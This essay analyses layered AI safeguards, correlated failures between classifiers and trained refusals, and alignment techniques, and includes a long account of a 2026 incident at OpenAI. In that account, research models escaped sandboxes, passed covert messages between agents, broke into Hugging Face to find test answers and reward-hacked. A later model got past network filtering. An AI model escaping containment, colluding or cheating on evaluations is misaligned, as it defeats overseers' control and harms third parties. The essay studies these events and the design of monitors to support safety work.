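Relying on a backup and overlooking a weak primary safeguard are also not entirely separate, because a good backup makes the weakness easier to miss. If refusal training fails in a product with no classifiers, users get dangerous answers and somebody eventually complains. With classifiers, the same failure produces a blocked request, which looks like success. The developer can still spot the problem by counting how often the classifiers block the model's answers. But if the classifiers block requests before the model responds, the developer's logs won't show what the model would have done.

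A backup can also lead a company to put less effort into the earlier layer, even if no one is careless. Imagine a company that faces 10,000 serious attacks a year, each of which would cost it $1 million if it succeeded. The model's refusals fail to stop 10 per cent of the attacks. Better training would reduce this to 1 per cent and cost $50 million.

Without a classifier, the training would prevent 900 successful attacks and save $900 million, well above its $50 million cost. With a classifier that stops 99 per cent of the attacks that get past the model, 891 of those 900 would fail anyway. The training would then prevent only nine successful attacks and save $9 million, so it would make sense for the company to spend the $50 million on something else.

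The decision depends on the classifier stopping 99 per cent of the attacks that reach it. Those attacks have already fooled the model, and they may be unusually good at fooling classifiers as well. If the classifier stops only 80 per cent of them, the training would have prevented 180 successful attacks and saved $180 million. The company would then have rejected training worth more than its price because it tested the classifier on attacks unlike those that reach it.

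OpenAI has openly loosened a model's refusals because of another safeguard, though that safeguard was vetted access rather than a classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug research trained "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and calls trusted access and responsible deployment "the primary safeguard". Organisations must show that they do legitimate research and can control who uses the model. OpenAI monitors their use and can withdraw access, but it doesn't run automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model writes them. The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

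The trade is reasonable because checking who is asking can often distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner when a refusal can't. It also reverses the usual order by making that check the primary safeguard and the trained refusals secondary. An outsider who ran a layer-off test on this model and found it unusually willing to discuss biology would be wrong to call that neglect, because OpenAI intended it and disclosed it.

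A developer may keep improving refusals even when its classifiers are strong. OpenAI greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's refusals after it had already strengthened its classifiers. Some developers also seem to rely on the model's own refusals from the start. The biology company LatchBio found that, unlike with the other models it had assessed, refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came mainly from the model and not from input classifiers or system flags. With a model like that, testing the finished product comes closer to testing the refusal training, because fewer other safeguards can hide a lapse.

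### The arithmetic of two layers

How much a second layer adds depends on which attacks it misses. Suppose two layers each miss 1 attack in 100, and 10,000 attacks arrive. The first layer misses 100. If the second layer stops those as reliably as it stops other attacks, it misses one of them, so the pair lets through 1 attack in 10,000.

But suppose a fifth of the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second. Then 20 of the 100 get through, or 1 in 500 of all attacks. Each layer still misses 1 attack in 100 when tested alone, but the pair lets through twenty times as many as the independent calculation suggests. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one weakness or event defeats several layers at once. Here the cause might be a style of jailbreak that works on both the model and the classifier, or a type of threat that the company left out of the policy it used to train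 both.

Testing the whole system is a slow way to find the overlap. If testers make 500 attacks, they have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no breach if the layers are independent, and about a 37 per cent chance with the overlap. Seeing no breach is therefore only modest evidence that the layers are independent.

Layer-off tests are much more efficient. The testers turn off the classifier, collect 100 attacks that beat the model, and then run those attacks with the classifier on. The layers look independent if the classifier misses one attack, and plainly aren't if it misses 20. The developer can do this before release, although attackers will later try things that aren't in the collection.

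On SecureBio's benchmark, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, which left nearly everything to the classifier. Overlap between the two layers therefore hardly mattered. If the classifier missed 1 request in 100, the two together would miss about 1 in 102, so OpenAI would in effect have had one layer while appearing to have two.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

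Alignment techniques can overlap in the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

To see how far real techniques share weaknesses, Dung and Mai compare seven of them against seven conditions that might defeat an alignment technique:

- **Cost:** making the system safe costs more than developers are willing or able to pay.
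- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Hard judging:** checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
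- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

The paper judges each pairing by argument, and by experiments where some exist. For example, researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained on human feedback, so such training evidently doesn't prevent it. But collusion isn't a problem for human feedback, because there is no second AI system to collude with. The table follows the paper's discussion of each technique.

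| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | Capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI system does some or all of the rating, using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same six as for AI feedback |
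| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalisation; perhaps cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model | Early deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Cost, capability; perhaps collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, bad generalisation; perhaps early deception and collusion |

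Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Each of the five conditions that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two. A developer that used all three would gain no protection against any condition that human feedback doesn't already handle. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since bad generalisation is the only weakness they clearly share. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways over one that fails less often but in the usual ways.

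These are judgements about what could go wrong, not measured failure rates. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may still fail on different occasions, so using both could help more than the table suggests. The table also weights likely and unlikely conditions equally. Some of the rankings depend on uncertain entries. For example, Dung and Mai count iterated amplification among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but they also say it could have as many as four, compared with two for representation engineering. They call the analysis exploratory and stress that it covers only a sample of techniques and conditions.

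### Do crude backups fail differently?

Dung and Mai leave monitoring and governance controls out of their comparison, but suggest that these controls are promising additional layers because they differ so much from alignment techniques. We can extend their argument by applying some of the same conditions to a crude backup, such as Anthropic's limit on outgoing data.

The limit only counts bytes, so a model that pretends to be aligned uses up the allowance as quickly as an honest one. The limit works even when a model's outputs are hard to judge, and it can't generalise badly because it isn't trained. A jailbreak that fools both a model and a classifier doesn't make a file any smaller. A sufficiently capable model or intruder might still break into the machine that enforces the limit, but that takes a different skill from persuading a model to answer a forbidden question.

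Many simple backups depend on the classifier they are meant to back up, so they usually fail when it misses an attack. A human reviewer who reads only the conversations that the classifier flags will never see the ones it missed, and an account ban that relies on the same flags will come too late or not at all. Reviewers who also read a random sample of conversations would be more independent, but they would catch few attacks unless the sample was large. A blocklist is partly independent, because it needs no classifier but does need someone to have found the material already.

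A crude backup can add more protection than its quality suggests if it is independent of the primary safeguard. In the earlier example, two layers together let through 20 attacks in 10,000. The second layer stops 99 per cent of all attacks but only 80 per cent of those that get past the first. A crude check that stopped 85 per cent of attacks, whatever tricks they used, would let through only 15 if it replaced the second layer. Added as a third layer, it would reduce the 20 to three.

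This gives a confident developer a good reason to add a crude check. Suppose the developer rightly believes that each of its two trained layers misses 1 attack in 100. It thinks the layers are equally likely to be independent or to overlap, so that a fifth of the attacks that one layer misses also get past the other. It faces 10,000 attacks a year, and each success costs it $1 million. The crude check would save $850,000 a year if the layers are independent and $17 million if they overlap, or about $8.9 million on average. If the check costs $5 million a year, the developer should buy it, even though its only doubt is whether the two layers fail together.

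The crude check also has to work. A wrong setting can make a byte limit or network cut-off useless while it still appears on the company's list of safeguards. Anyone relying on such a measure needs to run a layer-off test on it too, by switching off the monitor that would normally raise the alarm, trying to send harmless data out, and seeing whether anything stops it.

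## What did OpenAI's safeguards before and after the Hugging Face incident show?

In July 2026, a barrier that OpenAI had tested and trusted failed. The company was testing how good several of its models were at cyberattacks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. Some of the models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release.

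The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Many copies of the research model, each working as a separate agent, got stuck on these tasks. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. The unsolved set made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed. A few agents read the messages and refused to join in. Most agents wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader checked their method as well as their answers. It would have accepted the answers they already had, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

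Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 21 July it announced that its models were responsible.

### What OpenAI had left off

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and run the test without its production classifiers to estimate the most the models could do. This is a good reason, because a classifier that blocks hacking would make a dangerous model look harmless in a test of its hacking ability. A developer would have switched the classifiers off whether or not it trusted its sandbox, so their absence shows very little about OpenAI's confidence.

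The lack of monitoring is harder to explain. OpenAI ran its chain-of-thought monitors on many of its large training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have distorted the results, because it doesn't change what a model can do.

OpenAI said that, besides the classifiers, it had left off the protections it had described a day earlier in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), including monitoring of whole sessions, so that it could measure what the model could do. That would justify leaving off a monitor that interrupts a model halfway through an attack it is supposed to attempt, but not one that acts only when the model leaves the sandbox. OpenAI now requires monitoring in every tool-using evaluation of models at this level, while still measuring what they can do.

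OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives a better explanation. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models that its staff were using and on its largest runs of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for what works. It considered these "the highest-risk workloads" because they could combine strong models with access to tools, networks and sensitive systems. So OpenAI had ranked its work by danger, and a hacking test in a sandbox did not rank high enough to be a monitoring priority. Leaving out a backup is evidence of confidence only if the developer knew of the backup, could have used it and weighed its value. OpenAI comes close to meeting all three conditions.

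OpenAI was probably more confident in its sandbox than in its models' good behaviour. Harm could reach Hugging Face only if a model tried to get out and the sandbox failed to stop it, so monitoring would have looked unnecessary if OpenAI thought either was unlikely. OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated" and says that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. It had less reason to count on the models' behaviour, since another internal model had recently done unwanted things that OpenAI's tests had missed.

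OpenAI's conduct in early July also suggests that it was confident in its isolation of the agents. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed a known security hole, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the evaluations without the monitors, which it is unlikely to have done if it had doubted the isolation. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

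But an internal team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They were sincerely confident, but partly because the warning had not reached them. The restart was therefore not the company's considered judgement, since some of its staff had good evidence against the belief behind it.

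OpenAI later ran its current monitor on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result may overstate the monitor's ability, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. Running the models with ChatGPT's usual written instructions and surrounding software, a much simpler measure, also worked well. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, it reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The need for accurate measurement is a stronger reason to leave these instructions out of a test than to leave out monitors, since instructions that keep a model within bounds might also lower its score.

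### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training. It also paused inference (running a model to produce output) for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The table separates low-tech measures from more advanced ones introduced at about the same time.

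| Date in 2026 | Low-tech measures | More advanced measures |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Code service shut down; inference paused for runs with code execution or internet-capable tools | None at first |
| From 7 August | Astra restricted to higher-security environments | Monitoring of all tool-using work by Astra |
| Announced 18 August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; largest planned run held; staff expected to pause serious alerts they can't clear in 30 minutes | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above; alignment techniques at more stages of training |
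| 20 September to 1 October | Second pause, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models | A fresh training run, with better alignment, to replace the model that caused the pause |
| Announced 23 October | Training and evaluation moved offline | OpenAI's strongest models attack the barriers to find holes |
| Announced in November | Stop control that halts research output within 35 seconds | Automatic pause when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |

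OpenAI took the crude measures first because they work even before anyone knows what went wrong. On 20 July, it had only just connected its agents to the break-in and could not yet have known every route they had used, but it could stop the runs that might contain more of them. Retraining a model to behave better, or tuning a monitor to catch what the old one missed, requires some idea of the cause. The July shutdown is therefore evidence that OpenAI didn't know how far its sandbox had failed, rather than that it had concluded sandboxes don't work.

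The new monitoring combines advanced automated detection with a simple deadline for staff. Activation classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

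Under this rule, doubtful cases lead to a pause. If a needless pause cost $100,000 and letting a real escape continue cost $10 million, pausing would be cheaper whenever the chance that the alert was real exceeded 1 per cent. A developer could adopt the rule while believing that nearly all its alerts are false, so the rule is better evidence of how bad OpenAI thinks an escape would be than of how often it expects one.

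In September, the low-tech part of the safeguards failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model, in a training environment that was supposed to be restricted, found a gap in the network filtering and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, so the model kept running until someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff exceeded their 30-minute limit by about two hours.

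In this case, the sophisticated layer worked, but the simple layers behind it failed. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent levels of its network. In October, Campbell (2026) reported a larger change: OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training. Campbell attributed the change to a series of incidents.

OpenAI also tested the new barriers by having models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better to find such flaws before training resumes than afterwards. They also show that OpenAI has to keep checking that the environment is actually offline, even though a network cut-off is among the simplest safeguards.

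The last safeguard was a stop control. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every research workload in which a model produces output. It stops that output if someone intervenes or if the control system itself goes down. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the machinery stores its permission to run for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to reduce that delay to zero.

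The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. In September, two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run, so a fast switch would have saved little time unless the system triggered it automatically or staff used it promptly. The automatic pause is therefore at least as important as the 35-second figure in the headlines.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to all of the company's spending on computing. If inference made up half the cost of a training run, monitoring all of it would add about 10 per cent to the run's total cost.

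The cost-loss rule can turn the monitoring overhead into a limit on OpenAI's estimate of the risk, but only if we invent some figures. Suppose an evaluation uses $1 million of inference and costs $200,000 to monitor, an escape would cost the company $100 million, and the monitor would prevent half of that loss. Monitoring is then worth the money if *p*, the chance of an escape during that evaluation, is above 0.4 per cent. Leaving the monitor off before July would imply that OpenAI thought *p* was below 0.4 per cent, and requiring it in August would imply that it thought *p* was higher.

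Quantities other than *p* could have changed, so what looks like a measured loss of confidence may not be one. Each of the last three rows below changes one estimate and keeps the others the same.

| Invented case | *p* | Share of loss prevented (*r*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected saving | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.3% | 50% | $100 million | $150,000 | No |
| Less trust in the sandbox | 0.6% | 50% | $100 million | $300,000 | Yes |
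| More trust in the monitor | 0.3% | 90% | $100 million | $270,000 | Yes |
| Higher stakes | 0.3% | 50% | $1 billion | $1.5 million | Yes |

OpenAI had reason to revise all three estimates that summer. The escape was evidence about *p*, the monitor's success on the old records was evidence about *r*, and Astra's abilities raised *L*. An outsider can be fairly sure that OpenAI's estimate of *p* rose, because it had just seen its sandbox fail, but can't tell from its decision to pay for monitoring how much the estimate rose.

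Before July, OpenAI may also have underestimated how much an escape would cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the incident at between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost was certainly higher, since OpenAI also lost weeks of training. But a company that expected an escape to cost at most $15 million would skip the hypothetical monitor unless it thought *p* was above about 2.7 per cent. The missing monitors could therefore reflect an underestimate of the damage as much as great confidence in the sandbox.

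Monitoring also has a side benefit, which counts towards *B* in the cost-loss rule. OpenAI's monitors detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on a task. A model that learns to cheat is less useful to customers, so a company might accept part of the 20 per cent overhead simply to train better models. I still count the overhead as moderately good evidence of concern, because OpenAI already had partial monitoring with less overhead and chose to extend it to work it had previously thought safe enough to leave out.

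It is harder to estimate how much OpenAI lost by pausing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the July restrictions led to a sharp decline in computing on the company's reinforcement-learning workloads. In the week after the Astra restrictions began on 7 August, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of that drop. Those figures imply that total computing on these workloads fell by only about 2 per cent.

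The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reasonably concluded that the computing had moved rather than stopped. Restricting Astra delayed one important model but left few chips idle. OpenAI gave up more with the July measures, which left researchers fewer places to move their work, so those measures are the stronger signal. But OpenAI could hardly have kept running its old environment after learning that agents had taken it over, and any competent repair would have caused some of the July decline.

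### "Not a direct reaction"

On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Forlini reports. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives a milder version from the same day, that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards. The milder claim is plausible, but the stronger one conflicts with what OpenAI published.

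In its 18 August post, OpenAI wrote that it had paused inference "immediately following" the Hugging Face incident. Eight days later, it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards both "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra's capabilities. In September, it described the two-week training pause as a commitment it had acted on after the incident.

OpenAI shut down the code service 18 days before it found, on 7 August, that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, so that finding didn't cause the shutdown. The restrictions that began on 7 August applied only to Astra. OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and its Preparedness Framework already required it to slow the development of a model at this level until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*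 (2026). Because the Astra restrictions followed an existing rule, they reveal less about OpenAI's current beliefs than the shutdown, which departed from its usual practice.

OpenAI's version has some merit, because the company had added whole-session monitoring for long-running models before it understood the Hugging Face incident, so a wider tightening was already under way. But OpenAI also had a motive to play down the connection, since calling a safeguard a direct reaction comes close to admitting that the previous ones were inadequate. The legal risk was real. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, according to the news site that also published EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The statement to reporters is best read as true of the Astra restrictions and partly true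 of the monitoring, but it is not credible as an account of the July shutdown.

### Isolation, alignment or higher stakes?

OpenAI's decision to monitor sandboxed evaluations is the clearest sign that it lost trust in isolation. It had left them out of its monitoring when it thought the sandbox would hold, and included them after the sandbox failed. OpenAI also redesigned its network so that breaking into one workload or service would not by itself give a model internet access, which suggests it no longer assumed that any one barrier would hold.

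OpenAI lost confidence that a sandbox was enough on its own, but it did not abandon isolation. Offline training is a stricter form of isolation. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while a model is in research. EconoTimes notes that the company does not claim its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

OpenAI's doubts about alignment show most clearly in its decisions to hold or abandon training. It held its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", and it abandoned the model that escaped in September instead of resuming its training. If OpenAI had thought the model's behaviour was acceptable and only the network setting was wrong, it could have fixed the setting and carried on. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers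 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's measurements also supported this doubt. When the company looked back over a training run that had contributed to the July research model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, so training may have taught the model habits that it later used against Hugging Face.

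In an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, The Next Web reports. Pachocki also thinks that reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. If chain-of-thought monitoring is weakening, a plain network cut-off becomes more valuable, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes down.

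But this doubt mostly concerns models still in training. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI believes its present methods do not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm in research. A model at that stage may not have finished its alignment training, and researchers may run it in unusually large groups of agents. In the same weeks, OpenAI called alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour by the finished Astra. The two positions are compatible, and outsiders would be mistaken to treat offline training as a verdict on the product customers use.

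Higher stakes explain the measures that apply to Astra but not to weaker models, such as monitoring all its tool use instead of only its training and evaluation. They also explain the limits on public access to its most advanced cyber abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI announced its conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level. This meant that a safeguard failure could do more harm, but it did not show that any safeguard had become weaker.

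Two of the measures are hard to classify. The largest training run would presumably have produced a more capable model, so holding it could reflect higher stakes as well as doubt about alignment. OpenAI named alignment as something it wanted to establish first, which suggests doubt about alignment but doesn't prove it. The stop control may have more to do with another backup, an automatic shutdown that failed in September, than with any primary safeguard. By November OpenAI had a central system designed to keep working when other systems fail.

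### What has resumed

The two-week pause was over by 18 August, but OpenAI still had many Astra workloads on hold because they didn't yet meet its new security standard. It released Astra on 3 September. The second pause ended on 1 October. The post announcing offline training, published three weeks later, has a section on resuming work with stronger defences. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and it is unclear whether the training that resumed in October included it.

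OpenAI treated the pauses as temporary and kept the monitoring, the offline training and the stop control when work restarted. It may have thought it had repaired a particular fault but no longer trusted the arrangement that had let the fault do so much damage, or it may simply have adopted a higher standard for more capable models. These explanations are hard to separate while its models keep improving.

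OpenAI ends a model's isolation before releasing it to the public. Once a model kept offline during training has passed tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can catch unsafe actions, employees begin to use it outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞, and from then on relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring than on isolation.

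## What does it show when a crude product patch stays in place?

The safeguards OpenAI kept after its 2026 training pauses are too new to show whether it will still want them once its models improve. Companies have publicly patched consumer products for more than a decade, usually after an embarrassing failure, and journalists have sometimes checked years later whether the patch was still there.

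A patch here is a quick, narrow change that suppresses a failure without repairing its cause. A company that retrains its model and then drops the patch probably used it as a stopgap while working on a repair. If the patch is still there years later, the company may not trust its repair, or nobody may have had a reason to revisit it.

### Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labelled the people, places and objects in users' pictures. Within months, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, complained on Twitter that the app kept labelling photos of him and a friend as gorillas, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google apologised. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, announced that the team had removed the "Gorilla" tag from its database, according to PhoneArena's *Google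 Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*. He also said Google was working on "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

When the New York Times tested the app eight years later, it still wouldn't label gorillas. Business2Community reports that it wouldn't label baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys either. In a report that the AI Incident Database has archived, two former Google employees said the original error happened because the training data had too few photos of Black people and too few employees had tried the feature before its launch. Google had eight years to add more photos and testers, which would presumably have helped.

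Under the cost-loss rule, a company could think its image recognition was superb and still leave the label out, so the missing label doesn't show that Google still thought its software was poor. Suppose the missing label costs Google $100,000 a year in goodwill and another such mistake would cost it $100 million. Leaving the label out prevents the mistake entirely, so it is worth doing if the chance of a mistake in a given year is above 0.1 per cent. If the app sorts a billion photos of Black people a year, and a single error would cause a scandal, Google should restore the label only if its software makes this error less than once in a trillion photos.

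Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates in 2023 either, and Apple declined to comment, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the report. If Apple was only reacting to what happened to Google, the missing labels aren't evidence of how well its own software did in tests. Blocking a label also prevents only one form of the insult. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a writer complains that Apple's app confused a late grandmother, who was Black, with a late family dog. This is one anecdote, but blocking the word "gorilla" would not have prevented that mistake.

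It is unclear whether Google's block still exists. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says it was in place nearly a decade later, but describes no test. Google has since introduced a Gemini-based search in Photos, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that it was adding a way to switch back to the classic version. Anyone with photos of gorillas could test both. If gorillas appeared in the new search but not the old one, Google had probably just left the old label alone. If they were missing from both, Google may have chosen to carry the block over, unless the new search relies on the old labels.

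### Bing Chat's turn limit

Microsoft's first patch on Bing Chat lasted less than a week in its original form. During its public trial in February 2023, the chatbot made alarming remarks in long conversations. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other, according to *Bing Unbound*. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day, saying that long sessions tend to "confuse the underlying chat model", according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

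OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) explains that the limit ended each conversation before the trouble usually started, and that the user then had to begin a new topic with the earlier messages cleared. The limit did not make the model harder to confuse. Comeau's *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (2023) reports that Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day by 21 February. Microsoft expected to relax them further.

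Microsoft can hardly have repaired the model in four days. It had probably decided that the limit annoyed people more than necessary. It had expected little annoyance because most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Search Engine Land. But if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the 1 per cent leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, all of which the limit also cut short.

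Raising the limit in several small steps would be better evidence of growing trust than raising it all at once, if Microsoft checked for strange replies after each step and was prepared to lower it again. The reports from that month cover only the first step. It is unclear what limit, if any, remains in Copilot, formerly Bing Chat.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The cause was a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user sees it, according to an Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database. TechSpot lists five more names that triggered the same error, including Brian Hood and the American law professor Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to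 prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley.

Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards dates the filter to April 2023 in a comment under Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, so Hood's name had been on it for about 20 months when the public noticed. A legal threat is enough to explain the filter. OpenAI could train its models to invent fewer facts about people, but no amount of training would have let it promise Hood that the model would never repeat the false claim about him.

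OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" without retraining anything, as far as outsiders can tell. The other names stayed blocked and OpenAI wouldn't say why, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. So a company can remove a patch because it was a mistake, in which case the removal shows nothing about the model. But the correction does help explain why the other names stayed blocked. Until December 2024, OpenAI might have forgotten about them. Forgetting became a poor explanation once somebody had changed the filter while the press was covering it and left Hood on it. It is unclear whether those names are still blocked.

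### Long conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI has also kept and added to patches after retraining the model behind them. On 4 August 2025, it introduced pop-up reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents them as a way to keep users "in control of your time". Three weeks later, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed the same reminders among the safeguards for vulnerable users, and disclosed that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

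OpenAI didn't say it introduced the reminders because of this weakness. An outsider who saw the first pop-up on 4 August would have had no reason to suspect a weakness.

That September, OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models. This patch reveals more than most because the user and the possible harm are the same whichever model answers. It shows which model OpenAI trusted more, though not how much it trusted either.

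OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes settings that let parents block ChatGPT at certain hours and alerts that tell them if a teenager seems to be in danger. A small trained team reviews the alerts before parents receive them. OpenAI conceded that its guardrails were "not foolproof". The Oman Observer reports that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for safer media for children, had called parental controls "more like a Band-Aid" because they are hard to set up and easy for teenagers to get around.

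By late October 2025, OpenAI had a retrained model, and it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It then extended its other measures, which it could have begun to withdraw if they had been there only to buy time. In May 2026, it let adults nominate a friend or relative for similar alerts, and promised that a person would check each one before it went out (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). A week later, it reported that more training had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but still called the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge" (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In July, it expanded the break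 reminders and parental controls for teenagers (Priyadarshini, *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, 2026).

OpenAI could have good reason to trust its training more than ever and still be right to keep every backup. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share was still the same, that is about 1.35 million people a week. Even if the model responded properly to 99.9 per cent of them, 1,350 people a week would have received a bad answer.

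The alerts also have a purpose that no retraining could remove, because a teenager who is thinking of suicide needs help from another person even if ChatGPT has said all the right things. The reminders are more closely tied to the weakness that OpenAI disclosed, since they may shorten the conversations in which it appears. But a pop-up takes so little effort to maintain that OpenAI would probably keep it even if the weakness were fixed.

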